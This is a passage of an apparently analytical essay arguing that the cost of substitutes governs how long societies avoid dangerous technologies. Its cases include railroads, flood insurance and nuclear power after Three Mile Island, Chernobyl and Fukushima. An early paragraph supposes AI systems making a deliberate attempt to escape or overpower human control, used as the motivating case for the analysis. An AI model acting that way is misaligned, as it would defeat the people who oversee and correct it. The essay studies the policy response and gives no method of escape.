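# Economic value, substitutes and how long restraint lasts after technological disasters

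## The claim, and how to measure what restraint costs

When a technology causes a disaster, people often respond by using it less. Governments suspend licences, companies withdraw products, and scientists agree not to run certain experiments. Some of these decisions last for generations, while others are reversed within a year, sometimes before anyone has found out what went wrong. Public fear, lobbying, the strength of the law and the ease of cheating help explain the difference. One of the simplest explanations is that societies avoid a dangerous technology for as long as they can afford to do without it.

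In its strongest form, the claim is that the cost of going without a technology decides how long people go without it, and that the size of the disaster matters mainly at the start. Restraint lasts where a cheap substitute exists and erodes where giving the technology up is costly, even if the danger is as large as ever. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals, manufacturers had replacements to sell, and the cuts have held. By contrast, the American makers of leaded petrol took it off the market in 1925, after workers died of lead poisoning, and put it back on sale in 1926.

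*The future of AI is already written*, an essay by the automation startup Mechanize, argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, and that bans only cause delay. The claim about substitutes is more modest and easier to test, because it implies that restraint can last indefinitely where the alternative is good enough.

The claim bears directly on artificial intelligence. If AI systems made a deliberate, harmful attempt to escape or overpower human control, and people contained it, governments might well stop the development of similar systems. If the claim is right, how long they held off would depend less on how frightened people were than on how much income and military strength their countries gave up by doing so.

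### What counts as restraint

*Restraint* here means deciding to develop or use a technology less, or not at all, because of its dangers. A company that drops a product because nobody buys it is therefore not exercising restraint. Matthijs Maas uses the word more narrowly in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), for a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The wider sense suits disasters better because most responses to them are partial or temporary.

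A *halt* is restraint that stops an activity outright, either temporarily or permanently. A *safety rule* lets the activity go on under conditions, such as an inspection or a limit on exposure. But a safety rule can be so expensive to meet that it works as a halt, which is a common complaint about the regulation of nuclear power.

A *substitute* is another way of getting what the technology provides, at some price and quality. For a farmer who loses a pesticide, the substitute may be a different chemical, more weeding by hand, or a smaller harvest. Some substitute always exists in this sense, because people can always do without the technology, so the only question is how much worse off they are.

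Restraint can end for good or bad reasons. *Erosion* occurs when restraint weakens even though nobody has shown that the danger is smaller. *Justified lifting* occurs when restraint ends because somebody removed the danger or found it to be smaller than feared. If a regulator suspends a medicine after patients die, and chemists then trace the deaths to one contaminated batch, returning the medicine to sale is justified lifting. If the medicine returns because patients and the manufacturer complained, while the deaths remain unexplained, that is erosion.

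Real halts often end partly because of a fix and partly because restraint eroded, and cost makes the two harder to separate. The more a halt costs, the harder people work to find a fix, so an expensive halt may end early for good reasons. But people are also more tempted to accept a weak fix as a strong one. A short halt on a valuable technology is therefore poor evidence of erosion until someone has checked what changed during the halt.

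### Why total value is the wrong measure

The *cost of restraint* is the value of a technology minus the value of the next best substitute over the same period. It is a better guide to how hard a technology is to give up than the technology's total value. If a technology provides services worth $100 billion a year and the substitute provides services worth $97 billion, restraint costs $3 billion a year. Giving up a technology worth $10 billion a year with no substitute would cost more, the full $10 billion a year.

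The classic demonstration comes from American railroads. By the mid-twentieth century, many historians regarded the railroad as indispensable to the growth of the United States, citing how completely it had taken freight from canals and rivers. The economic historian Robert Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, objected that this shift proved very little, because a slightly lower price would have been enough to move the traffic.

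Fogel proposed measuring what he called the "social saving": the cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railroads, minus the actual cost with them. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a survey of the method, gives the general formula as

social saving = (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity after the innovation.

Fogel first applied it to the wheat, corn, beef and pork that travelled from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890. The result depends almost entirely on the substitute.

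Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than one cent by train. About 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat were shipped, and Fogel assumed an average distance of 900 miles, so using wagons would have added about $2.9 billion. Including livestock and road upkeep, the total was about $4 billion, more than a third of the gross national product. Fogel judged that a loss of that size would have set the economy back two decades.

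The Midwest also had boats, however. All the cities that collected the region's grain and meat lay on navigable water, and boats charged less per ton-mile than trains did. On freight charges alone, water would have been $38 million *cheaper* than rail. Fogel then added the costs that those charges left out:

- $6 million for cargo lost on the way
- $16 million for moving goods from one vessel to another
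- $48 million for larger stocks in the eastern cities, to cover slow journeys and the five months a year when the water routes closed
- $20 million for wagons to cities away from the water
- $18 million in interest on canals and river works that taxpayers had funded

The total saving is $70 million, about 0.6 percent of a gross national product of some $12 billion. Fogel rounded this up to "about 1 per cent" and reckoned that losing a full 1 percent would have delayed the country's development by roughly three months. For the same freight in the same year, then, doing without trains would cost a third of national output if the next best alternative is a wagon, but less than a hundredth if it is a boat.

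The usually quoted figure is higher because it covers more. Leunig recounts that Fogel's 1964 book added short hauls and other kinds of freight, though not passengers, and put the ceiling at 4.7 percent of gross national product in 1890. Leunig also reports the historian Albert Fishlow's finding that only 8 percent of the total saving came from the trunk lines. These main routes mostly ran where good water transport already existed, while the valuable lines replaced wagons.

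Economists have found reasons to think 4.7 percent is too high and stronger reasons to think it is too low. The method pushes the figure up by assuming that people would have shipped exactly the same things at any price, when some farmers would have moved or grown something else. Leunig calculates that if a price falls to a tenth of its old level, and halving the price doubles the quantity demanded, the true gain to consumers is only about 26 percent of the social saving.

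Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) argue for a higher number in *Growth Off the Rails*. They use census records to show that American manufacturers in this period generally employed too few workers and bought too few materials, for reasons that may include scarce credit and weak competition. An extra dollar spent on inputs brought in more than a dollar of revenue. Railroads led factories to expand, and each expansion produced a surplus that Fogel's method does not count. They estimate that without railroads, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower, in addition to a direct loss of 2.7 percent, a figure they take from Fogel. If fewer people would have settled in the country as a result, the loss comes to 27 percent.

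New canals would also have been a poor replacement for railroads, although Fogel argued that Americans would have dug more of them. Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimate that removing the railroads would have cut the value of farmland by 64 percent, and that feasible new waterways would have made up only 13 percent of that loss. Fogel's comparison of boats with trains therefore holds only on routes that already had water. For a technology that many other industries use, a direct comparison with the substitute is the right place to start, but it can miss most of the cost.

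### Who bears the cost and who captures the value

The people who press to end restraint respond to what they themselves stand to gain, not to the nation's total losses. They may therefore be determined to defend a technology that society could give up at little cost. Fogel's example shows how much private and national gains can differ. A Chicago wheat merchant earns nine cents on a bushel that sells for ninety. If trains cut the cost of shipping by two cents, the merchant's profit rises by 22 percent, which is enough reason to abandon boats at once. If every merchant does the same, the country saves just $3.3 million.

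A company's loss can also be much smaller than society's. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the railroad companies captured only 7 percent of the social return on their capital. The rest went to others, such as farmers, manufacturers and workers. If a disaster had closed the lines in 1890, the companies would have protested loudest but borne only a small part of the loss.

This problem affects most historical evidence on the subject. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises several cases of costly restraint, and its main doubt is that nobody knows who could have captured the value. Covid vaccines might have arrived sooner if researchers had deliberately infected volunteers to test them. That would have benefited the world enormously, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. The piece also points to a bias among regulators,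 who take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well.

Restraint should therefore erode fastest where the people who lose from it are few, know what they are losing, and can influence the decision. Substitutes also matter because the firms that sell them profit from restraint and so have a reason to defend it. A fair test of the claim needs to measure both the cost to society and the cost to the people who can end restraint.

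### A small model

A simple model makes the reasoning exact. It is an illustration constructed for that purpose, and its numbers come from no data. Let *felt danger* be what people would pay, per year, to stay clear of the technology. It starts at R0 just after the disaster and fades at a rate λ. The cost of restraint, in the same units, starts at C0 and grows at a rate g as the technology becomes more useful:

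felt danger at time t = R0·exp(−λt)

cost of restraint at time t = C0·exp(gt)

Restraint begins only if R0 is larger than C0. It ends at the time T when the two are equal. Setting R0·exp(−λT) = C0·exp(gT) and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(R0/C0) / (λ + g).

Suppose R0 = 100 and λ = 0.10, so felt danger halves about every seven years. If restraint costs 5 and the cost stays flat, it lasts about 30 years. At a flat cost of 50, it lasts about 7 years. If the cost starts at 50 and grows by about half each year (g = 0.4), restraint lasts about 1.4 years. The table adds some variations, all with R0 = 100.

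| Starting cost C0 | Growth of cost g | Fading of felt danger λ | Restraint lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | about 30 years |
| 50 | 0 | 0.10 | about 7 years |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | about 6 years |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.10 | about 1.4 years |
| 50 | −0.05 | 0.10 | about 14 years |
| 50 | −0.10 | 0.10 | does not end |
| 50 | 0.4 | −0.30 (danger grows) | about 7 years |
| 50 | 0.4 | −0.40 (danger grows) | does not end |

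The third row shows that the cost on the day of the disaster is not enough to predict how long restraint will last. Restraint ends sooner for a technology that is cheap to give up today but growing fast in value than for one that costs ten times as much to give up but whose value stays constant. A negative g means that the substitute is catching up. If it catches up at least as fast as memory fades, restraint becomes permanent, even if it was expensive at first.

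In the last two rows felt danger grows, perhaps because new incidents keep occurring or because the technology itself is becoming more powerful. If r is the rate of that growth, then λ = −r, and the ratio of felt danger to cost at time t is (R0/C0)·exp((r − g)t). If r is at least as large as g, a ratio that starts above 1 never falls to 1, and restraint does not end. This matters for any technology whose usefulness and danger have the same source, because greater capability would increase both. However, the model includes only *felt* danger, so danger that grows unnoticed does not prolong restraint.

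The model leaves out parliaments, lobbyists and courts. The model also doesn't separate erosion from justified lifting, because a real fix and simple forgetting both appear as a fall in felt danger. Actual restraint can outlast T, since a rule that has lost its public support may remain law for years because nobody bothers to repeal it.

### Whether felt danger really fades

The best evidence for the fading term comes from floods. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied how many Americans bought flood insurance before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so owners decide each year whether to pay for separate cover. In the year of a flood, the number of policies per person was 8 percent higher than the year before. The increase peaked at 9 percent one year later, then shrank steadily. After nine years Gallagher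 could no longer distinguish it from zero.

The study is useful here because the price of flood insurance hardly changed. The federal government sets the premiums, does not raise them for a home that has flooded, and kept them nearly constant in real terms. Rising premiums therefore cannot explain why people dropped their cover, which leaves a change in how they saw the danger. Gallagher also considered whether towns had built defences that made them safer, which would make the decline something like justified lifting. The evidence is against this, since most large flood-control works date from before 1980, and cover rose and declined in the same way when the same community flooded again.

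Expensive floods produced no larger response than cheaper ones, which fits the idea that the scale of a disaster matters less than people expect. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one raised their insurance cover by about a third as much as flooded communities did, so news as well as experience makes people feel more at risk.

Gallagher could not determine whether residents forget or newcomers replace them. Cover fell back faster in places with growing populations, which suggests replacement, but counties with high in-migration showed no clear difference. Either process could also affect institutions, where officials retire and new voters replace those who remember a disaster.

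The model's λ of 0.10 looks slow compared with the rate for these homeowners. At 0.10, 41 percent of the original felt danger would remain after nine years. With λ = 0.30, which is closer to the flood data, the case that lasted about 30 years would last 10, and the case that lasted about 7 years would last a little over 2.

Memory does not always fade, though. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) found that the increase in insurance after one very large storm vanished within three years inside the official flood zone, but was highly persistent just outside it, where insurance is voluntary and few people had bought it. Plausibly, people inside the zone already knew about the risk and were briefly alarmed, whereas people outside it had learned something new. If so, a disaster that reveals an unsuspected danger should affect behavior for longer than one that confirms a familiar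 danger. Campaigners can also keep a memory alive. AI Impacts observes that opponents of deliberate-infection trials still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, decades after it ended.

Flood insurance is also an imperfect stand-in for public policy. An insurance policy lapses if the owner merely forgets to renew it, while a law stays in force until somebody acts to end it. The flood studies are therefore good evidence that alarm fades, but weaker evidence about how soon restraint ends afterwards.

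### What would count against the claim

Two kinds of case would count against the claim. In the first, a society goes without a valuable technology for decades even though it has no good substitute. A candidate is solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for an outlay of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet nobody has deployed it. In the second, people return to a dangerous technology even though something equally good was available at the same price. That would suggest that habit, ideology or lobbying by a few producers had led them to return.

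The claim is only worth testing if we measure the cost of restraint using evidence other than whether the restraint lasted. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes the success of bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand, and he may well be right. But if the only sign of low demand were that the bans held, the explanation would fit any outcome, because we would be inferring the cost from the outcome itself. Prices, quantities, and forecasts from before the outcome was known are more reliable evidence.

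The strongest evidence would come from following a single case while its costs change. Technologies differ in many ways besides their substitutes, so a comparison between, say, petrol and weapons cannot isolate the effect of cost. But a war or shortage sometimes sharply raises the price of a substitute while the memory of the disaster and the known danger stay the same. If the claim is right, restraint should weaken soon after the price rises. If restraint lasts for years at the higher price, something other than cost is keeping it in place.

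## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Nuclear power makes a good first test because countries responding to the same accidents had very different alternatives. Coal, gas, oil and dams produce the same electricity as a reactor, at prices that vary from place to place. If the price of the substitute determines how long restraint lasts, countries rich in fuel should have given up reactors readily after an accident, and countries without fuel should have kept building them.

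### The two accidents

On March 28, 1979, a water pump failed at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not show that the valve was open, so operators did not realise they were losing water. They turned off the pumps that fed the core, and about half the core melted. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that people within 16 kilometres received about 0.08 millisieverts of radiation, compared with the roughly 2 millisieverts Europeans get each year from natural sources. No study has found any effect on health.

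The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On April 26, 1986, operators were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it spun down, until the diesel generators started. They ran the reactor at low, unstable power and withdrew almost all of its control rods. In this Soviet design, the nuclear reaction speeds up when the cooling water boils, while in most other designs it slows down. Explosions wrecked the reactor, which had no containment building, and the fire that followed spread radioactive material for about ten days.

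Csereklyei counts 58 deaths from the Chernobyl explosion and the highest doses of radiation. About 315,000 people had to leave their homes. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* gives an estimate of tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts spending on clean-up and compensation at nearly a trillion dollars.

In the 15 years before Chernobyl, about 20 new reactors a year came into service worldwide. In 1991, five years after the accident, only four did. The accident does not necessarily explain this drop, because reactors take a long time to build. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) gives an average of almost seven and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation. Construction of a typical reactor that opened in 1991 would therefore have started in 1983 or 1984,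 before the accident. Orders and construction starts are a better guide than openings to what people decided after the accidents.

### France, the United States and Italy

France had little oil, and after the oil crisis of 1973 its government announced the Messmer Plan, a huge programme of reactor building, without a public or parliamentary debate. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) quotes a slogan of the time: "In France, we do not have oil, but we have ideas." France kept building after Three Mile Island, and by the mid-1980s reactors supplied 65 to 70 percent of its electricity. Construction later slowed, which Csereklyei suspects was due more to overcapacity than to Chernobyl, since the country sometimes had to reduce its reactors' output.

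The United States had plenty of coal and gas. Its regulators issued no construction permits for new reactors between 1979 and 2012. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45 percent of the commercial capacity they had ever ordered, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*. But the country kept most of its existing reactors, which still produce about a fifth of its electricity.

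That split between old and new reactors fits the claim well. AI Impacts cites estimates that electricity from a new American reactor costs $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, compared with $44 to $73 from a gas plant. Keeping an existing reactor running costs only about $29, because its owner has already paid for the construction. It is therefore cheap to forgo a new reactor but expensive to close an old one, and Americans gave up many new reactors while closing few old ones, even though new designs are generally safer. New York's Shoreham plant was one exception. Lanouette reports in *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* that it took 12 years and $4.2 billion to complete, and it never went into regular operation.

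Italy is harder to explain. In a 1987 referendum on three technical questions about nuclear power, the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent of the vote on each, and by 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. Italy imported most of its energy, as France did, so a simple version of the claim predicts that it would have kept them. A pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 called the closures a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, which AI Impacts converts to about €1.8 billion a year. That figure may well be too high, since it comes from politicians who wanted to build reactors. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 percent of voters rejected their plan.

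Italy could manage without nuclear power after its vote partly because it had only four plants. Oil prices had also just collapsed after Saudi Arabia roughly tripled its output from 1985. In France, closing every reactor in 1987 would have removed most of the country's electricity.

Sweden also held a referendum, but it depended much more on its reactors than Italy did. After Three Mile Island it decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but at the end of that year about two thirds of its plants were still running and produced some 40 percent of its electricity. Swedes and Italians both voted for restraint, but only Italy, which had little to lose, carried it out on time. Even so, cheap oil cannot explain why Italy stayed out of nuclear power through the high fuel prices of the 2000s. Some of the difference between Italy and France must come from who made the decision, since French voters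 never had a direct say.

Fossil fuel resources also influenced which countries built reactors in the first place. *Why is nuclear power not used in more countries?*, from Lund University's IIIEE, summarises a study by Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell of the 70 largest countries. The study found that between the 1960s and 1980s, every rich or large country with fast-growing electricity demand introduced nuclear power, except those with very large fossil fuel resources, such as Australia, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. This is good evidence that cheap substitutes discourage adoption. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because a country that never needed reactors could go without them even if it did not fear them.

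### How long the effect of an accident lasts

Csereklyei's study covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. It measures the capacity, in megawatts, of the reactors that each country started building each year. In simplified form, the main equation is

log S(t) = a + b·log S(t−1) + c·log E(t−1) + accident effects + country effect.

S is the capacity started and E is the country's total energy use. The country effect accounts for whatever makes one country build more than another throughout the period. Each accident effect starts in the year of the accident and ends some years later.

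Since the year each accident's effect ended is unknown, Csereklyei tried every combination of end dates for the effects of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Lucens, Switzerland (1969), which took 30,504 regressions per country. Csereklyei kept the combination that best fitted each country's record, then ran one regression on all the countries together.

Three Mile Island had no detectable worldwide effect on construction starts. Its coefficient was −0.02, or −0.15 when the equation also allowed for a general time trend, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. Chernobyl's coefficients were −0.82 without the trend and −0.54 with it, both reliably different from zero. Csereklyei interprets the −0.82 to mean that countries would have started 82 percent more capacity without Chernobyl. The exact effect is larger because the equation uses logarithms. Since exp(−0.82) is about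 0.44, construction starts ran at about 44 percent of the expected level, or about 58 percent with the time trend.

The effect wore off in some countries but not in others. The best-fitting end dates were 1995 for China, 1999 for India and 2005 for South Korea. In Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, the effect lasted until the end of the data. Japan showed no negative effect. Csereklyei concludes that an accident's effect can wear off after ten to thirty years but need not. The thirty-year figure cannot come from Chernobyl, which happened only 23 years before the data end. It seems to be based on the United States, where work on new reactors resumed more than thirty years after Three Mile Island.

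These dates are rough. Csereklyei chose them because they fit the data, which makes the final result look more certain than it is. Csereklyei acknowledges that some are implausible, such as the one implying that a Swiss accident in 1969 held back reactor building in China. The estimated effect of Chernobyl also includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1986, such as slower growth in demand. Csereklyei found no effect from oil prices, interest rates or inflation, but only the United States and South Africa had complete data on the last two.

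The result most relevant to the claim about substitutes is that countries that imported more of their energy built more reactors, in two of the three versions of the equation. Adding imports hardly changed the estimated effect of the accidents. But the claim requires that an accident reduce building by less in countries that depend on imports, which Csereklyei did not test directly. Japan and South Korea fit this pattern, since both have little fuel and are hard to reach by pipeline. China and India fit it less well, because both have large coal reserves and returned to building early. Their demand for electricity was growing so quickly that they may have wanted every source they could get.

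Some of the decline in restraint was justified lifting rather than erosion, because reactors had become safer. Engineers modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, and newer designs have cooling systems that work without power. A country that started building again in 2005 was therefore building safer reactors than the ones it had stopped building.

### Whether American utilities had already stopped

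A serious complication in the American case is that utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, point out that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Both that paper and Hultman and Koomey (2013), *Three Mile Island*, report that about 40 percent of all cancellations came before 1979.

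Utilities had planned for more growth in electricity demand than occurred. Demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3 percent after the oil shocks. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak times. They had 27 percent more in 1974 and 35 percent more in 1975, and the surplus stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission was still forecasting that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. According to Scientific American, 500 would have met average demand.

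Koomey and Hultman add other causes. Companies began construction with as little as 10 percent of the design complete, which made expensive changes more likely. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers and moved the risk of cost overruns from customers to investors. Interest rates rose to about 20 percent, which was costly for plants that take years to earn revenue. But rates peaked between 1979 and 1981, after the last order, so they cannot explain why orders stopped. They better explain why utilities abandoned reactors they had already begun.

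The accident probably contributed to that second wave. Poberejsky and Gex count 94 reactors under construction in 1979, of which utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. Utilities cancelled 32 reactors under construction between 1980 and 1984, but had cancelled only three before the accident, when most cancellations were of reactors they had not started building.

Poberejsky and Gex go much further, estimating that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. Their "synthetic control" is a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble the United States before 1979. The method works only if the mix would have continued to resemble the United States without the accident. That is hard to believe when American utilities had a large surplus of capacity and no new reactor orders. Csereklyei's large estimate for the United States has a similar weakness. Construction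 starts some years after a reactor is ordered, so part of the fall in construction starts after 1979 reflects utilities' earlier decisions.

Cost and restraint are also hard to separate. AI Impacts reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and attributes the increases to safety rules that changed during construction. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. If opposition drove up costs, some of what looks like an economic decision was restraint. But Koomey and Hultman note that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

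On balance, Three Mile Island did not end the American nuclear boom, though it contributed to the cancellation of plants that were already in trouble and made a revival harder. For a utility with too much capacity, the best substitute for a new reactor was often to build nothing. Restraint cost such a utility very little, as the claim requires, but for the same reason it might have stopped building without any accident.

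### Sellers of substitutes

Cheap fuel lowers the cost of doing without reactors, and it also enriches people who want others to give them up. The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang have studied the second effect since Chernobyl, and one of their early results looked like strong evidence for it. The abstract of Qian (2023), *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, reports that nuclear power's slowdown in democracies was larger where fossil fuel reserves were large.

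The result last appeared in Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power Investment*, an abstract for a January seminar. The full draft from July, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, lists data on reserves among its sources but gives no estimate of how reserves affected the response to Chernobyl. The result is also missing from their abstract in the American Economic Association's conference session *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025). The economists do not explain the omission. They may have changed their focus, or the result may not have held up. Until they publish the estimate, it is weak evidence.

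The full draft by Makarin and colleagues shows that growth in the number of operating reactors slowed after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. In the simplest version of the analysis, the average democracy added about 0.7 fewer reactors a year, and other countries showed no change. But democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, so a general slowdown would have shown up mostly there. The draft also counts reactors in operation, which reflect decisions made years earlier. Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend to calculate that the United States lost 173 reactors because of Chernobyl, while Poberejsky and Gex attribute the loss of about 200 to Three Mile Island. The two studies largely count the same reactors, many of which were already absent from the order books before either accident.

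The evidence on lobbying is more persuasive. Makarin and colleagues identified 381 fossil fuel companies that donated to American political campaigns between 1979 and 2014. Compared with other companies, their donations rose by about 40 percent in the 1986 election cycle and were 49 percent higher over the following decade. These estimates are imprecise, and the increase came mostly from more companies giving, with no clear rise in the amount each one gave. Oil companies also had other reasons to seek influence in Congress in 1986, when oil prices had just collapsed.

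Makarin and colleagues then compared how the same members of Congress voted when they received more or less money from fossil fuel companies. Before Chernobyl, members were no less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more. Afterwards they were less likely to, and the change was concentrated in close votes, where between 40 and 60 percent voted yes. The companies may have sent money to members who were already turning against nuclear power, which would produce the same pattern.

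The economists also collected articles from the three largest dailies in each state and used ChatGPT to sort them by their attitude to nuclear power. After Chernobyl, a newspaper whose share of fossil fuel advertising had been 10 percent higher printed roughly 2 percent more anti-nuclear articles. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, so editors may have been protecting a source of income without being asked.

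In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. From 1983 to 1989, the average member gave 0.02 anti-nuclear speeches a month. After Chernobyl, members sponsored by mining unions gave about 0.13 more a month than that average, or roughly one extra speech every eight months. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the mining-sponsored members did not start talking more about hospitals or clean air, so the increase is hard to explain as a general concern for safety.

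This lobbying better explains why restraint lasted than why it began. It could not have ended American orders, which had stopped eight years before Chernobyl. Only seven of the 37 bills that the economists classed as most important dealt with building, licensing or closing plants.

Many voters feared nuclear power without lobbyists persuading them to. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of fallout from Chernobyl. Municipalities with more fallout voted more heavily for the anti-nuclear Green Party in 1988, even after the study adjusted for earlier views on nuclear power. Fuel prices and national lobbying are similar across municipalities in the same country, so neither is likely to explain the difference.

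Even if the result on reserves is replicated, either cost or lobbying could explain it. A country with a lot of coal can replace reactors cheaply, and it also has mine owners and miners who want it to. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which the substitute is cheap but its sellers are politically weak, or expensive but its sellers are politically strong.

| Situation after an accident | If cost decides | If lobbying decides |
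|---|---|---|
| Cheap imported fuel, few domestic sellers | Restraint lasts | Restraint fades |
| Expensive domestic coal, powerful miners | Restraint fades | Restraint lasts |
| Fuel prices rise sharply | Restraint weakens | Restraint holds, since sellers have more to spend |

Britain resembles the case in the table's second row. Its coal board wanted to close many mines it considered unproductive, and its government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on the miners. The miners' allies protested, but Csereklyei's best-fitting dates show more British reactor building in the first years after Chernobyl. This slightly supports the cost explanation, although the dates are rough and Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power.

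Ukraine comes closer to the third row. Its parliament imposed a moratorium on new reactors in 1990, which stopped work on three that were partly built. After the Soviet Union broke up, the price of Ukraine's once cheap fuel rose towards market levels. Parliament lifted the moratorium in 1993, only seven years after the accident, and Ukraine later finished all three reactors. According to the Kennan Institute, nuclear plants came to supply more than half the country's electricity. Restraint gave way when energy became scarce, even though Ukraine had its own coal mines, politically influential miners and as much reason as any country to remember Chernobyl. But the whole economy was collapsing at the time, so price was not the only thing that had changed.

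### What the United States forgoes

AI Impacts estimates that Americans give up $16 billion a year, or about 4 percent of total electricity sales, by making new reactors too expensive to build. It gets this figure by assuming that a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would move from coal to nuclear power, and that nuclear electricity would cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal under different regulation.

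The $20 comes partly from an author who argues that reactors could generate electricity for as little as $30 per megawatt-hour, against $50 for coal. AI Impacts checks this against South Korea, which builds reactors for about a quarter of what they cost in the United States. If construction makes up 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, then Korean construction costs would reduce an American price of $150 to

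150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = $60 per megawatt-hour.

Coal costs $70 to $160 on the same basis, and gas costs $40 to $70. The estimate therefore depends on whether better regulation could lower American costs to Korean levels, given that wages, suppliers and experience all differ between the two countries. AI Impacts does not estimate how much of the extra cost is due to any accident.

The value of the reactors also depends on which fuel they replace. If they replace gas, the direct saving is close to zero, and gas has become the more likely alternative. Its share of American electricity rose from 24 to 40 percent between 2010 and 2022, while coal's fell from 45 to 20 percent. Forgoing the reactors also means more climate damage and deaths from air pollution. AI Impacts puts these at about $30 billion and 20,000 deaths a year if the reactors would have replaced coal, and about $20 billion and 2,000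 deaths a year if gas.

Those losses are large, but they hardly appear in the accounts of the utilities that choose what to build. A utility compares a new reactor with a gas plant and finds the gas plant cheaper. Most of the harm from choosing gas falls on people who breathe the pollution or live with a warmer climate, and few of them know that a reactor was an option.

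## Nuclear power after Fukushima, and its return

The years since 2011 allow a closer test of the claim than a comparison between countries. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan, several countries closed reactors or voted against building them. Fuel prices then jumped twice, first in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Europe lost most of its Russian gas, and again in 2026, when war in the Middle East all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Neither event made reactors safer or changed what people knew about Fukushima, so if the claim is right, restraint should have weakened soon after each jump.

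### Japan's shutdown and what it cost

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude-9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted. Japan then had 54 reactors, which produced roughly 30 percent of its electricity. Over the following months, their owners shut down the ones still running as each came due for maintenance.

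Japan has almost no oil or gas, so it replaced the reactors largely with imported fuel, and liquefied natural gas (LNG) from Qatar played a significant role (S&P Global, 2026). Japan restarted its reactors slowly, even though a country so dependent on imports should have found restraint expensive and abandoned it early. The first two reactors to restart under new safety rules did so only in August and October 2015, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. By July 2026, 15 had restarted, just over a quarter of the original number. Another 18 are operable but still need permission, and the owners of eight of those have not applied for it, according to World Nuclear Association's *Japan*.

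The shutdown also led to deaths from cold, according to Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020). The switch to fossil fuels raised electricity prices, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. For the accident itself, the economists counted an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Extrapolated to the whole country, deaths from higher prices probably exceeded that combined total within four years.

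Because the shutdown came after the Fukushima accident, the deaths attributed to it should arguably be compared with those from future accidents it might have prevented. On these figures, the shutdown saved lives only if running the reactors would have caused an accident as deadly as Fukushima more than once every four years. Japan had operated commercial reactors since 1966 and had suffered one such accident. The conclusion therefore holds unless the next accident was likely to be much worse. The extrapolation is a bigger weakness, because the regions outside the study may have had different winters, prices or heating.

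Whatever the exact number of deaths, no family could know that a relative had died because the reactors were shut, so the harm, though large, gave no group a reason to demand a restart.

### Why the restarts took so long

Japan's restarts look more like a justified lifting of restraint than an erosion of it. In 2013 a new regulator issued stricter safety requirements, and each reactor has to pass its own review. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, by Japan's economy ministry (METI), says that companies suspended operation to add safety measures and restarted some plants once those were in place. The ministry favours nuclear power, so one would expect it to say this, but the timing supports its explanation.

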